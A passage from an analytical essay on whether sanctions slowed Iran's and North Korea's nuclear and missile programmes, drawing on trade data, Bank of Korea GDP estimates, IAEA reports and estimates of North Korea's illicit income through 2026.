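There is less evidence about Iran's missile work than about its nuclear work, because inspectors never counted missiles as they counted centrifuges. The UN panel's 2011 finding covered both. The pressure was most likely to slow work on solid-fuelled missiles, because Iran depended on imported ingredients for the fuel. Iran did not test its Sajjil-2, a solid-fuelled missile with a range of about 2,000 km, for at least two years after February 2011. The International Institute for Strategic Studies argued in July 2012 that sanctions had halted Iran's development of long-range missiles.

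In November 2011 an explosion at a missile base near Tehran killed Hassan Tehrani Moghaddam, the general who had led the missile programme. Losing him and part of the workforce could have delayed testing even if Iran had all the ingredients it needed. Iranian commanders have also said that a range of 2,000 km is enough, so Iran's lack of an intercontinental missile may be partly a choice.

Any delay did not stop Iran from building a large arsenal of shorter-range weapons. In 2019, under the heaviest sanctions it had yet faced, Iran attacked Saudi oil facilities with drones and missiles that got past Saudi and American air defences, according to Bajoghli, Nasr and their co-authors in the *Preface for How Sanctions Work*. By 2022 Russia was using Iranian drones in Ukraine. In April 2024 Iran launched around 300 missiles and drones at Israel in a single night, according to Manara Magazine's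 *Book Review* (2024). Sanctions may have affected the range and quality of these weapons more than their number, but no reliable estimate exists of what Iran would have built without sanctions.

The 2015 deal put no limits on missiles, and Iran kept developing them while its centrifuges were in storage. This rough comparison suggests that Iran's nuclear restraint in those years came from the agreement, not from a general shortage of money or a loss of interest in advanced weapons.

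### Bombing, snapback and the missing figures

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States also bombed them on 22 June. The IAEA assessed from satellite images that the attacks had extensively damaged the main enrichment plant at Natanz, destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant there and probably done very significant damage at Fordow. The attacks also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts. No financial measure had had a comparable physical effect, and this damage should not count as a success for sanctions.

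The bombing also ended the inspections that every earlier comparison depends on. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium. Iran had told the IAEA on the first day of the attacks that it would take special measures to protect its nuclear material, so much of the uranium may have survived the strikes.

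Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure in late August, citing Iran's violations of the 2015 deal. The threat seemed to have some effect for a few weeks. On 9 September, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The German broadcaster DW reported that Iran had sought an agreement in order to prevent snapback. UN sanctions nevertheless returned on the night of 27 to 28 September. Iran then said it would suspend the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information.

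This fits the view that threatening sanctions can win concessions that imposing them then undoes. But it is weak evidence, because Iran was also trying to avoid another attack. Inspectors returned to some of the undamaged sites, according to Kayhan Life's *Checking Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Is Long Overdue, IAEA Report Says*, but Iran never let them into the bombed ones.

In December 2025 the Quincy Institute's *Costly Adaptation, Not Capitulation* predicted that the renewed pressure would make Iran poorer and war more likely, but would not lead Iran to restrain its nuclear programme. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the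 main Natanz plant by 3 March and severe damage to a heavy water production plant later that month. In June, The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* reported that Iran's enriched uranium had become a major obstacle in talks to end the war.

Nobody can yet measure the effect of snapback on enrichment. Damage to the plants would be enough to explain low enrichment since June 2025, and if Iran has secretly resumed, nobody outside the country has published figures showing how fast. The naval blockade has reduced Iran's income far more than earlier sanctions did, so it should be a better test of whether lost income slows the work, but without inspectors there is no measure of the work to compare with the income.

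In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against (Washington Examiner, *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*). The referral did not restore inspectors' access. In its report of 13 November, the IAEA still could not say where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency was asking Iran for gradual measures that would let inspectors return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

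Since the war began in February 2026, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. Iran told the UN nuclear agency that it could not discuss wider inspections while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). At a board meeting six days after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

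## Did financial pressure cut North Korea's income?

Outsiders have had no clear view of North Korea's economy for decades, so they rely on its trading partners' customs records and calculations made in Seoul to estimate its losses. These sources are good enough to show that North Korea lost most of its export income in 2017 and 2018. They are much less useful for measuring the effect of the US action against a single bank that made financial sanctions famous.

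### Banco Delta Asia

In September 2005 the US Treasury used section 311 against Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, alleging that it had served a North Korean front company that distributed counterfeit money and smuggled counterfeit tobacco. Macau's banking authorities then froze 50 North Korean accounts worth $24 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*. Most reports round the sum to $25 million.

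The bank also traded North Korean gold. *Banco Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea* reports that the bank's lawyers acknowledged it had bought 9.2 tonnes in the three years to September 2005, for a commission of $1.50 an ounce, and that the sales raised $120 million for Pyongyang. That is $40 million a year, more than the total in the frozen accounts. The bank's commission comes to only about $440,000 over the three years, far too little to justify losing access to dollars.

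According to Wertz, other banks around the world began closing North Korean accounts for fear of a similar penalty, although the Treasury's action named only Banco Delta Asia.

The freeze also disrupted the six-party talks, in which the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia were negotiating over the nuclear programme. North Korea stayed away for more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. backs release of N. Korea funds*, and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. In February 2007 it agreed to shut its plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon, but refused to carry out the agreement until it got the money back.

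Washington then barred American banks from holding correspondent accounts for Banco Delta Asia in March 2007 (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta Asia*). But in the same month it agreed that the frozen money could go to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing (U.S. Treasury, *Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds*). Banks, including the Bank of China, were unwilling to handle the transfer even with American permission, and the money did not leave Macau until 14 June.

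Juan Zarate, who worked on terrorist financing at the Treasury and then at the White House, discussed the case prominently in his book *Treasury's War* (2013). He thought it showed an unusual kind of power, because a notice about one small bank had led banks around the world to pull back from North Korean business.

Those who think the case's diplomatic harm outweighed its benefits disagree about what the mistake was. McGlynn (2007), in *Banco Delta Asia, North Korea's Frozen Funds*, blamed the action against the bank for undermining the talks. Klingner (2007), in *Banking Transfer Plays to North Korean Demands*, objected to the American decision to link the bank case to the talks, because he thought it set a dangerous precedent for bargaining with North Korea and Iran.

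Zarate is right about the banks. North Korea is unlikely to have delayed a nuclear agreement over $25 million alone, so it was probably also worried about its wider access to banking. But the United States used this leverage mainly to get North Korea to carry out an agreement that the freeze was delaying. The freeze may have influenced when North Korea tested its device, but it is unlikely to have affected whether the country could build one, since that work takes years.

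None of this shows how much income North Korea lost, because a customer who loses an account in Macau may open another elsewhere or carry cash.

### The export bans of 2016 and 2017

The Security Council's later trade bans had a much clearer effect. According to Wertz, North Korea's trading partners reported buying more than $3 billion of its goods in 2016 but only $254 million in 2018, a fall of more than 90 per cent. Total trade fell by 48.8 per cent in 2018 alone, according to *The Effect of Sanctions on the DPRK* (Gordon, 2025). DPRK stands for the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, North Korea's official name.

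China accounted for most of this loss. Its share of North Korea's trade rose from 38 per cent in 2006 to 91 per cent in 2016, according to The Asan Forum's *Sanctions and Nuclear Weapons are Changing North Korea*. In October 2017 China reported importing no North Korean coal, iron ore or fish, and its total purchases from North Korea were 60 per cent lower than a year earlier. The loss came mainly from China's decision to enforce a trade ban at its border, not from action by banks.

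North Korea's currency held up even though the trade deficit tripled to $1.5 billion in the year to October 2017. Informal traders still exchanged about 8,000 won for a dollar, whereas Iran's rial has collapsed under pressure. The Asan Forum suggested that North Korea's government might be spending its reserves. Not all of the lost exports reduced output, because some of the unsold coal seems to have gone to North Korean power stations. Anecdotal reports suggested that the electricity supply improved.

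The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimates North Korea's output each year. The growth rates below come from its annual releases, such as *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2018* (2019), and from The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). The index compounds these rates.

| Year | Sanctions and border | Change in output | Output (2016 = 100) | Source |
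|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Coal ban with a broad exemption | +3.9% | 100 | Bank of Korea, 2017 |
| 2017 | Main export bans adopted | −3.5% | 96.5 | Bank of Korea, 2018 |
| 2018 | Bans in force | −4.1% | 92.5 | Bank of Korea, 2019 |
| 2019 | Bans in force, border open | +0.4% | 92.9 | Bank of Korea, 2020 |
| 2020 | Bans in force, border closed | −4.5% | 88.7 | Bank of Korea, 2021 |
| 2021 | Bans in force, border largely closed | −0.1% | 88.6 | Bank of Korea, 2022 |
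| 2022 | Bans in force, border largely closed | −0.2% | 88.5 | Bank of Korea, 2023 |
| 2023 | Border controls easing, arms sales to Russia begin | +3.1% | 91.2 | The Korea Times, 2026 |
| 2024 | Growing trade with Russia | +3.7% | 94.6 | The Korea Times, 2026 |
| 2025 | Growing trade with Russia and China | +3.5% | 97.9 | The Korea Times, 2026 |

Output fell about 7 per cent between 2016 and 2019, before the pandemic. Sanctions probably caused most of the fall. The lost exports were worth nearly $3 billion, or about 8 per cent of national income on the Bank of Korea's current estimate. Bad weather also contributed. Gordon mentions record low rainfall in 2017 and attributes the slight recovery in 2019 to better harvests. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 1 per cent a year, output in 2019 was about 10 per cent lower than it would have been.

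The next fall, of nearly 5 per cent, happened mainly because the government closed its own border in early 2020 and stopped almost all trade. The Security Council has adopted no new sanctions on North Korea since December 2017. When the government eased its border controls in 2023, trade rose by 74.6 per cent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Economy Grows for the First Time in 4 Years*, although the UN bans remained in force. Sanctions may still have made the closure more damaging by leaving the country with less foreign currency to draw on.

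North Korea's output was still about 2 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2016, although most economies grew over those nine years. A Bank of Korea official pointed out in July 2026 that output had passed its 2017 level, but sanctions had already made 2017 a bad year.

Exports have not recovered in the same way. They came to $470 million in 2025, led by goods such as wigs and prepared feathers, while imports reached $2.66 billion, according to NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth*. Recorded exports were less than a sixth of their 2016 level. North Korea's imports were more than five times its recorded exports, so it must have covered the difference by other means.

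### How weak the figures are

According to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*, North Korea has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s or budget totals in actual amounts since the early 1980s. The Bank of Korea estimates the North's income by applying South Korean prices and value-added ratios to production estimates from South Korean government agencies. A value-added ratio is the share of a product's price that remains after subtracting the cost of inputs. The method therefore assumes that this share is the same for a North Korean steel mill as for a South Korean one, although the North Korean mill is probably less efficient. Some specialists think the results are too optimistic.

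The direction of a large change is more trustworthy than its size. A fall of 4.1 per cent in 2018 fits the collapse in trade, but a change of 0.1 or 0.4 per cent is too small to mean anything with data like these.

The Korea Times puts national income in 2025 at $33.79 billion, while Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025* puts output at $26.6 billion. The second figure is adjusted for inflation and the first is not, so the gap between them does not measure money earned abroad.

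Customs data are precise, but they omit smuggling and most of the trade that breaks sanctions. A South Korean human rights group and the British research group Data Desk concluded that banned coal and mineral exports had rebounded via a shipping network running through China and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026).

### Who investigates now?

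Until 2024 the main public source on this hidden income was the UN Panel of Experts, which the Security Council created in 2009 to investigate breaches of the sanctions. It published 20 reports. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate while the panel was investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia, according to MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). The panel disbanded the following month, but the sanctions remain legally binding.

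The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to continue the panel's work. It is not part of the UN, and China and Russia are not members. It attributes many of its findings to "an MSMT participating state" without providing a document that outsiders could check, and all its members want the sanctions enforced. According to Wertz, the panel had also faced political pressure because the Council's members disagreed. Still, China and Russia found it harder to dismiss a UN body's findings as the work of rivals.

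North Korea rejects the team's work. In October 2026 the 11 countries and the European Union issued a statement highlighting the MSMT's findings. North Korea's foreign ministry called the statement a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

### What replaced the lost exports

North Korea began to focus on stealing cryptocurrency around 2017, as sanctions tightened and its economy worsened, according to MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). It stole at least $1.19 billion in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including nearly $1.5 billion in a single theft that February from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The US State Department later put the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department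 of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

The country also earns money from IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* estimates that they bring in between $350 million and $800 million a year. Other North Koreans work abroad on building sites and in factories. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, although the Security Council had ordered every country to send them home by the end of 2019. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages.

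Russia has become a large customer for North Korean weapons. One MSMT member reported that Russian ships carried as many as 9 million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea in 2024, and that North Korea also supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles that year. North Korea sent more than 11,000 troops in late 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group, estimated that 4.2 to 5.8 million shells and rockets of two common calibres arrived between August 2023 and March 2025. The two counts cover different periods and types of munitions, but the gap is large enough to make any dollar value for the trade very uncertain.

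| Income | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded exports of goods | $470 million (2025) | Omits smuggling and arms |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | At least $1.19 billion (2024), over $2 billion (2025) | Value when stolen, before laundering costs |
| Workers abroad | $450–800 million (2025) | Wide range for the number of workers |
| IT workers | $350–800 million a year (2024) | Probably overlaps with workers abroad |
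| Arms sold to Russia | "Billions" of dollars (2024) | No itemised prices, and some payment in goods |

The two estimates for workers should not be added together, because the total for workers abroad probably includes some IT workers, who can earn up to $10,000 a month. If the low ends of the MSMT's ranges for income and number of workers correspond, and the high ends do too, each worker abroad brings in between about $8,000 and $12,600 a year. Yet the MSMT gives average wages in Russia as only $7,500, and pay in China is generally lower.

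The figures for 2024 are also hard to reconcile. According to the MSMT, cryptocurrency theft provided about a third of North Korea's foreign-currency revenue that year. This implies a total of roughly $3.6 billion, including $2.4 billion from other sources. Subtracting about $360 million for recorded exports and between $450 million and $1.6 billion for workers' earnings leaves between $0.4 billion and $1.6 billion from arms sales, well short of "billions". Russia may have covered the rest with oil, food and military equipment, which would help North Korea without appearing as foreign currency.

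The MSMT concluded that North Korea probably earned more foreign currency in 2024 than before the sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Before adjusting for inflation, that is plausible, since the $3.6 billion for 2024 is more than the roughly $3 billion of exports in 2016. But North Korea also earned money from workers abroad in 2016, and American prices have risen by about 30 per cent since then, so the real value of its earnings may only have returned to roughly the old level.

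This recovery does not mean that the export bans had no effect. North Korea went several years with much less export income, and it now depends heavily on a war that will end and on thefts that vary greatly from year to year. Without the Bybit theft, the total stolen in the first nine months of 2025 would have been under $300 million. Some of the new income might have come even without sanctions, because Russia would have wanted shells and the exchanges would have had weak security.

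### Set against the cost of the weapons

Published estimates of the nuclear and missile programmes' cost are low compared with these sums. In 2022 the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean state research body, estimated that North Korea had spent $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion on nuclear development over several decades. It put the cost of 33 ballistic missiles launched in the first half of that year at $400 million to $650 million. By that estimate, the Bybit theft alone was worth about as much as North Korea's total nuclear spending up to 2022.

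The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which opposes nuclear weapons everywhere, put North Korea's nuclear spending at $642 million in 2021. Its method assumes that the country spends about 35 per cent of national income on its armed forces, and about 6 per cent of that on nuclear weapons. With the Bank of Korea's income figure for 2025, the same assumptions give:

$$\$33.8\text{ billion} \times 0.35 \times 0.06 \approx \$0.7\text{ billion}$$

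An estimate built like this can't be used to test whether sanctions reduced the weapons budget, because it falls whenever estimated national income falls, even if the government hasn't cut nuclear spending.

The comparison with stolen cryptocurrency also has limits. As in Iran, the government can pay for much of the work in its own currency, and its foreign currency earnings must also cover ordinary imports. In 2025 North Korea needed about $2.2 billion to cover the gap between its goods imports and its official goods exports. Laundering also takes a share of what the hackers steal. Even so, if the published cost estimates are within a factor of two or three of the truth, the government could fund the programmes in a year like 2025 if it prioritised them.

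Sanctions may have shifted some of the country's earnings towards the organisations that build its weapons. The coal, textile and seafood industries employed ordinary workers, and Gordon notes that the losses fell especially on women. Hackers and IT workers, by contrast, answer to the state. According to the MSMT, the ministry that manages the nuclear weapons programme and the department that oversees ballistic missiles both run IT teams that earn foreign currency.

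## Did North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes slow down?

North Korea could probably pay for its weapons in most years, but sanctions may still have slowed the work by making equipment harder to get. The pace of that work is harder to measure than Iran's was before 2025. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, so outsiders count nuclear tests and missile launches, which the government can bring forward or put off for political reasons. They estimate the rest from satellite images and photographs in state media.

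### The record since 2005

The table lists each main tightening of sanctions and what North Korea did in the same period. Many of the missile entries come from *North Korea Missile Launch Activity*, a fact sheet that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation updated in January 2026.

| Period | Sanctions | Nuclear work | Missiles and rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | US action against Banco Delta Asia (September 2005), first UN sanctions (October 2006) | First test (October 2006) | First launch of the long-range Taepodong-2 |
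| 2009 | Wider UN arms ban and cargo inspections (June) | Second test (May), inspectors expelled | Failed satellite launch (April) |
| 2010–11 | FATF countermeasures (2011) | Enrichment plant revealed (2010) | No launches |
| 2012–13 | Two UN resolutions (January and March 2013) | Third test (February 2013) | First satellite in orbit (December 2012) |
| 2016 | US secondary sanctions, section 311 designation, tougher UN resolutions (March and November) | Fourth and fifth tests (January and September) | First flights of an intermediate-range missile |
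| 2017 | UN export bans (August, September and December) | Sixth test (September) | First intercontinental missiles (July and November) |
| 2018–21 | No new UN sanctions | No tests | No launches in 2018, short-range launches from 2019 |
| 2022 | No new UN sanctions | No tests | At least 73 missiles |
| 2023 | No new UN sanctions | No tests | At least 36 missiles, first solid-fuel intercontinental missile (April) |
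| 2024 | UN expert panel disbands (April) | Annex built at the Kangson enrichment site | At least 30 launches |
| 2025 | No new UN sanctions | No tests | Ballistic missiles on six occasions |
| 2026 | No new UN sanctions | Second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, extension to the first | Ballistic missiles on 19 occasions by 4 November |

North Korea launched missiles far more often as sanctions grew. By the Center's count, it made 43 launches from 2003 to 2009, or about six a year, and more than 272 from 2012 to 2025, or about 19 a year. Its failure rate fell from roughly half before 1994 to about 23 per cent under Kim Jong Il and about 15 per cent between 2011 and 2023. (Some of that improvement probably comes from firing more short-range missiles of proven types, which are less likely to fail than a new design.)

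The number of occasions on which North Korea fired ballistic missiles fell from 31 in 2022 to six in 2025, then rose to 19 by 4 November 2026. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 59 ballistic missiles fired on the 31 occasions in 2022. With cruise missiles, that year's total was at least 73. The 2026 figure is a South Korean media count, cited in Wu's Chinese-language report for Newtalk, *又來…第19次？* (2026). It can't be compared with the 59 missiles of 2022 because it counts occasions, and North Korea can fire many missiles on one occasion. The Korea Times' *N. Korea fires multiple missiles toward East Sea* (2026) reported a salvo of about a dozen on 29 October, which counts as one of the 19.

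Changes in UN sanctions can't explain those swings, because the Security Council adopted no new sanctions in that period. Exports may explain part of the dip. North Korea reportedly sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, over three times the number of launches the Center recorded in North Korea that year. Since it could export that many, it probably wasn't launching fewer because it was short of missiles.

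The missiles also became more capable. In July 2017 North Korea flew its first intercontinental ballistic missile, the Hwasong-14. It and its early successors used liquid fuel, which usually takes time to load and gives an enemy a chance to strike first. Crews can store a solid-fuel missile ready to fire. North Korea first flew a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-18, on 13 April 2023, according to a database kept by the Washington think tank CSIS (2023). The larger Hwasong-19 followed in October 2024, and North Korea unveiled a Hwasong-20 in 2025.

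North Korea went from its first intercontinental missile to its first solid-fuel one in less than six years. For nearly all of that time, the export bans were in force and national output was well below its 2016 level. The border was also closed for about half of it. North Korea might have finished sooner with more money, but this pace is hard to reconcile with the view that lost income strongly limits the programme's speed.

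### Warheads and enrichment

SIPRI, a Swedish institute that publishes yearly estimates of nuclear arsenals, estimated that North Korea had about 60 assembled warheads in January 2026, with enough material for at least 90. Its January estimates had been about 20 in 2022, 30 in 2023 and 50 in both 2024 and 2025. The estimate therefore rose by an average of ten warheads a year, though some of the increase may reflect changes in analysts' assumptions.

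The margin of error is enormous. SIPRI cites estimates that North Korea could have had anywhere between 330 and 1,860 kg of highly enriched uranium at the beginning of 2025, as well as about 40 kg of plutonium. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its yardstick for the amount needed for one bomb. If the uranium is 90 per cent enriched, the range works out as

$$\frac{330 \times 0.9}{25} \approx 12 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{1860 \times 0.9}{25} \approx 67$$

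bombs. Suppose sanctions had reduced uranium production by a third. The loss would be large in military terms, yet nobody could detect it in estimates this wide.

It is much clearer that North Korea is expanding its capacity to enrich uranium. In a report dated 28 August 2026, the IAEA identified a new two-storey building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex as the site's second enrichment plant, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The agency matched state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un in June with satellite images of the building's construction. The photographs show centrifuge cascades on both floors, and the IAEA thought the building could hold up to 28. It also saw signs that an annex built in 2024 at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had started enriching uranium in January.

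Then, in November, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that North Korea was extending the original Yongbyon plant too. Construction began in mid-September and the outside was complete by late October, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The extension alone is weak evidence that North Korea can get all the centrifuges it wants, because a building can't enrich uranium without them, and the cascades in the June photographs are better evidence.

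Grossi had said in April that he expected a "significant increase" in enrichment capacity but that it was "not easy to calculate" without a visit, according to Euronews (2026). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said in January that the North could produce material for 10 to 20 nuclear weapons a year, a figure quoted in *North Korean Sanctions are not leading to Denuclearization* (2026). Even the low end would match the annual growth in SIPRI's warhead estimates since 2022, and the new plants may not yet have added much to the stock. Sanctions are not preventing a large expansion now, whatever effect they had on the programme's early pace.

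### The UN panel's case for a delay

The strongest official statement that sanctions slowed North Korea's weapons programmes dates from May 2013, three months after the third nuclear test. In its *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2013), the UN panel concluded that sanctions had not halted the nuclear and missile programmes but had "in all likelihood considerably delayed the timetable". It added that the financial sanctions and the ban on arms trading had "choked off significant funding". All seven panel members signed the report, including the experts from China and Russia.

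The panel did not say how long the delay was, or what timetable it was comparing with. It reasoned partly that sanctions were hampering North Korea because the country kept using a variety of techniques to get round controls. This evasion is good evidence of extra cost, because North Korea would not hide shipments without a reason, but it is weaker evidence of delay, since a buyer may start earlier or order spares to keep the work on schedule.

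In December 2012 North Korea put a satellite into orbit for the first time, and South Korea salvaged parts of the rocket. The panel examined the debris and reported that North Korea had made most of the first stage itself. But some sensors, switches, cables and other electronics were foreign, and most of them looked like common commercial products. The panel took the need to import "even mundane components" as a sign of weak domestic industry and dependence on foreign trade.

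This dependence means that blocked purchases could have delayed the programme. Even a missing cable can hold up a rocket, and the panel documented seizures, including one of metal that it suspected was for nuclear use. However, the foreign parts the panel examined came from a rocket that had just worked. Ordinary commercial parts are also the hardest to block, because they have so many lawful buyers that a seller has little reason to suspect a new one.

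Enforcement was also patchy in those years. Only 96 countries, half the UN's membership, had ever reported on how they were carrying out the sanctions. The panel sent 44 communications to governments, companies and individuals over the year and got 17 responses. It recommended controls on seven more kinds of material and equipment, because nuclear experts broadly agreed that North Korea could expand its enrichment programme with items just outside the existing limits. If sanctions with these gaps caused a considerable delay, stricter sanctions might have caused a longer one.

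The panel held roughly the same view for several years. In 2010 it found that sanctions had "significantly constrained" North Korea's arms exports, an important source of foreign earnings, according to UN News' *Sanctions against DPR Korea biting but country remains defiant* (2010). Arms Control Today's *Sanctions Seen Slowing N. Korea Progress* summarised another panel report, which found that sanctions "appeared to have slowed" nuclear and missile development. In its 2014 report, the panel saw no need for new measures "in order to further slow" the programmes. But one small body, whose job was to monitor the sanctions, wrote all these reports, so they are much closer to one repeated opinion than to several independent findings.

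The dates of the nuclear tests are partly consistent with a delay in the early years. North Korea waited about 31 months between its first and second tests, then almost 45 months before its third. The longer gap followed the UN resolution of June 2009. North Korea also launched no missiles in 2010 or 2011. However, Kim Jong Il was ailing and preparing to hand power to his son in those years, and he died in December 2011. North Korea also continued to work on its programmes. It revealed its first enrichment plant in 2010, and in the summer of 2011 it began building a new launch pad, larger than its existing one.

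After 2013 the gaps between nuclear tests became much shorter as sanctions became much tougher. The fourth test came 35 months after the third, the fifth eight months later and the sixth 12 months after that. This doesn't refute the panel's finding, because a delayed programme can still reach its goals and even speed up to make up lost time. But the panel was judging the narrower sanctions of 2006 to 2013, so its finding can't support the claim that the export bans of 2016 and 2017 slowed the weapons work, although people who defend sanctions in general sometimes use it that way.

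North Korea has not tested a nuclear device since September 2017. This nine-year gap is by far its longest, yet enrichment expanded throughout, so the earlier 45-month gap between tests is not, on its own, good evidence of a shortage.

### Did sanctions make North Korea a better buyer?

John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of MIT judged sanctions much less favourably in *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016). They found that sanctions had in some ways made North Korea's state trading companies better at obtaining goods. These companies, which they call "North Korea, Inc.", buy both lawful and illicit goods for the government.

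The mechanism is mostly higher pay for middlemen. Sanctions make it riskier to act for a North Korean buyer, so the buyer has to offer a higher fee, which attracts middlemen with better connections and more experience who would not have taken the work before. According to MIT News's summary of the finding, North Korea also became resistant to sanctions by building up its business operations inside China. Its buyers could then deal with suppliers much as local firms do.

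In a 2016 lecture, Park called the result a "sanctions paradox", in which the weapons programmes improved while sanctions increased (reported in Asia Society's *The Sanctions Paradox*).

Some invented numbers show how procurement can improve even as it becomes more expensive. Suppose a buyer pays a middleman for each attempt, whether or not the goods arrive.

| | Fee per attempt | Chance of delivery | Average cost per delivery |
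|---|---|---|---|
| Small trader, before sanctions | $10,000 | 50% | $20,000 |
| Professional, before sanctions | $40,000 | 90% | $44,000 |
| Small trader, under sanctions | $15,000 | 15% | $100,000 |
| Professional, under sanctions | $60,000 | 80% | $75,000 |

Before sanctions, the buyer uses the small trader, and only half of the orders arrive. Sanctions make the small trader poor value, so the buyer switches to the professional. Four-fifths of orders then arrive, but each delivery costs nearly four times as much.

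Whether this helps a weapons programme depends on its budget. A buyer with $1 million would get 50 deliveries before sanctions and only 13 afterwards. A programme with the same budget that needs ten deliveries is unharmed, and may finish sooner because fewer orders go missing. Procurement denial is therefore much weaker against a government with spare foreign currency, even if the controls are just as strict. North Korea seems to have had spare foreign currency lately. A US investigation has also blamed it for stealing more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, which North Korea denies.

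The example also raises a problem for the stronger claim that sanctions left North Korea better supplied than it would have been without them. The buyer could have hired the professional before sanctions, for less money, but preferred not to. Sanctions pushed it into a more reliable arrangement but gave it no new option. For the stronger claim to hold, sanctions must have taught North Korean companies something or brought in middlemen who would otherwise have stayed away. Park does argue that the companies learned as they went. But North Korea's trade with China was growing quickly in those years anyway, and that growth would probably have attracted capable middlemen without sanctions.

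Progress under sanctions is also weak evidence for the paradox, because the programmes would presumably have improved over a decade anyway. Park and Walsh's study appeared a year before China began enforcing the broad export bans at its border, so it describes a system that worked when China was lenient.

Park and Walsh's findings can be reconciled with the UN panel's. New controls can delay a programme while its buyers look for other routes, and the delay fades once they find them. If this is what happened, the panel observed the delay in 2013 and Park and Walsh described the adaptation in 2016. It would also mean that a list of banned goods becomes ineffective unless governments keep updating it. This sequence is plausible but unproven, because nobody has published figures on how long North Korean orders took to arrive before and after each resolution.

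### What a few years would have been worth

If sanctions did delay North Korea, part of the benefit can be expressed in warheads. A programme that produces $r$ warheads a year and runs $d$ years late has

$$\Delta N = r \times d$$

fewer warheads at any given date. With SIPRI's recent average of ten a year, a two-year delay would mean that North Korea had 60 warheads in January 2026 when it would otherwise have had 80. The gap lasts only as long as production does. If the government stops at 200, it will have 200 in either case, just two years later.

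A later start on intercontinental missiles was probably worth more, because it postponed the date at which North Korea could threaten American cities. The United States and its allies had longer to build missile defences and to negotiate before that date. There was also a chance that something else would end the programme first. If a settlement or a change of leadership had a 3 per cent chance of stopping it in any one year, a three-year delay would have given a chance of

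$$1 - 0.97^3 \approx 9\%$$

that it ended before the missile flew. That is worth having when the alternative is a permanent nuclear threat, though it is no basis for a policy by itself.

Diplomats made little use of the time. The six-party talks last met in 2008. In February 2012 North Korea agreed to pause its tests in return for American food aid, but the agreement collapsed when the North launched a rocket that April. Kim and President Trump did not meet until 2018, after the sixth nuclear test and the first intercontinental missiles, and their talks broke down the following year. Observers cited by ABC News say North Korea has since taken steps to build more enrichment plants, at Yongbyon and elsewhere.

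North Korea also demands more than it once did. In 2007, negotiators could still bargain over shutting one reactor. Kim now says he could return to talks if the United States drops its "hostile policy" and respects the country's status as a nuclear state. A delay is most valuable before a government has the weapon, when it has less to give up, and North Korea was past that stage by 2018.

### Home manufacture and Russian help

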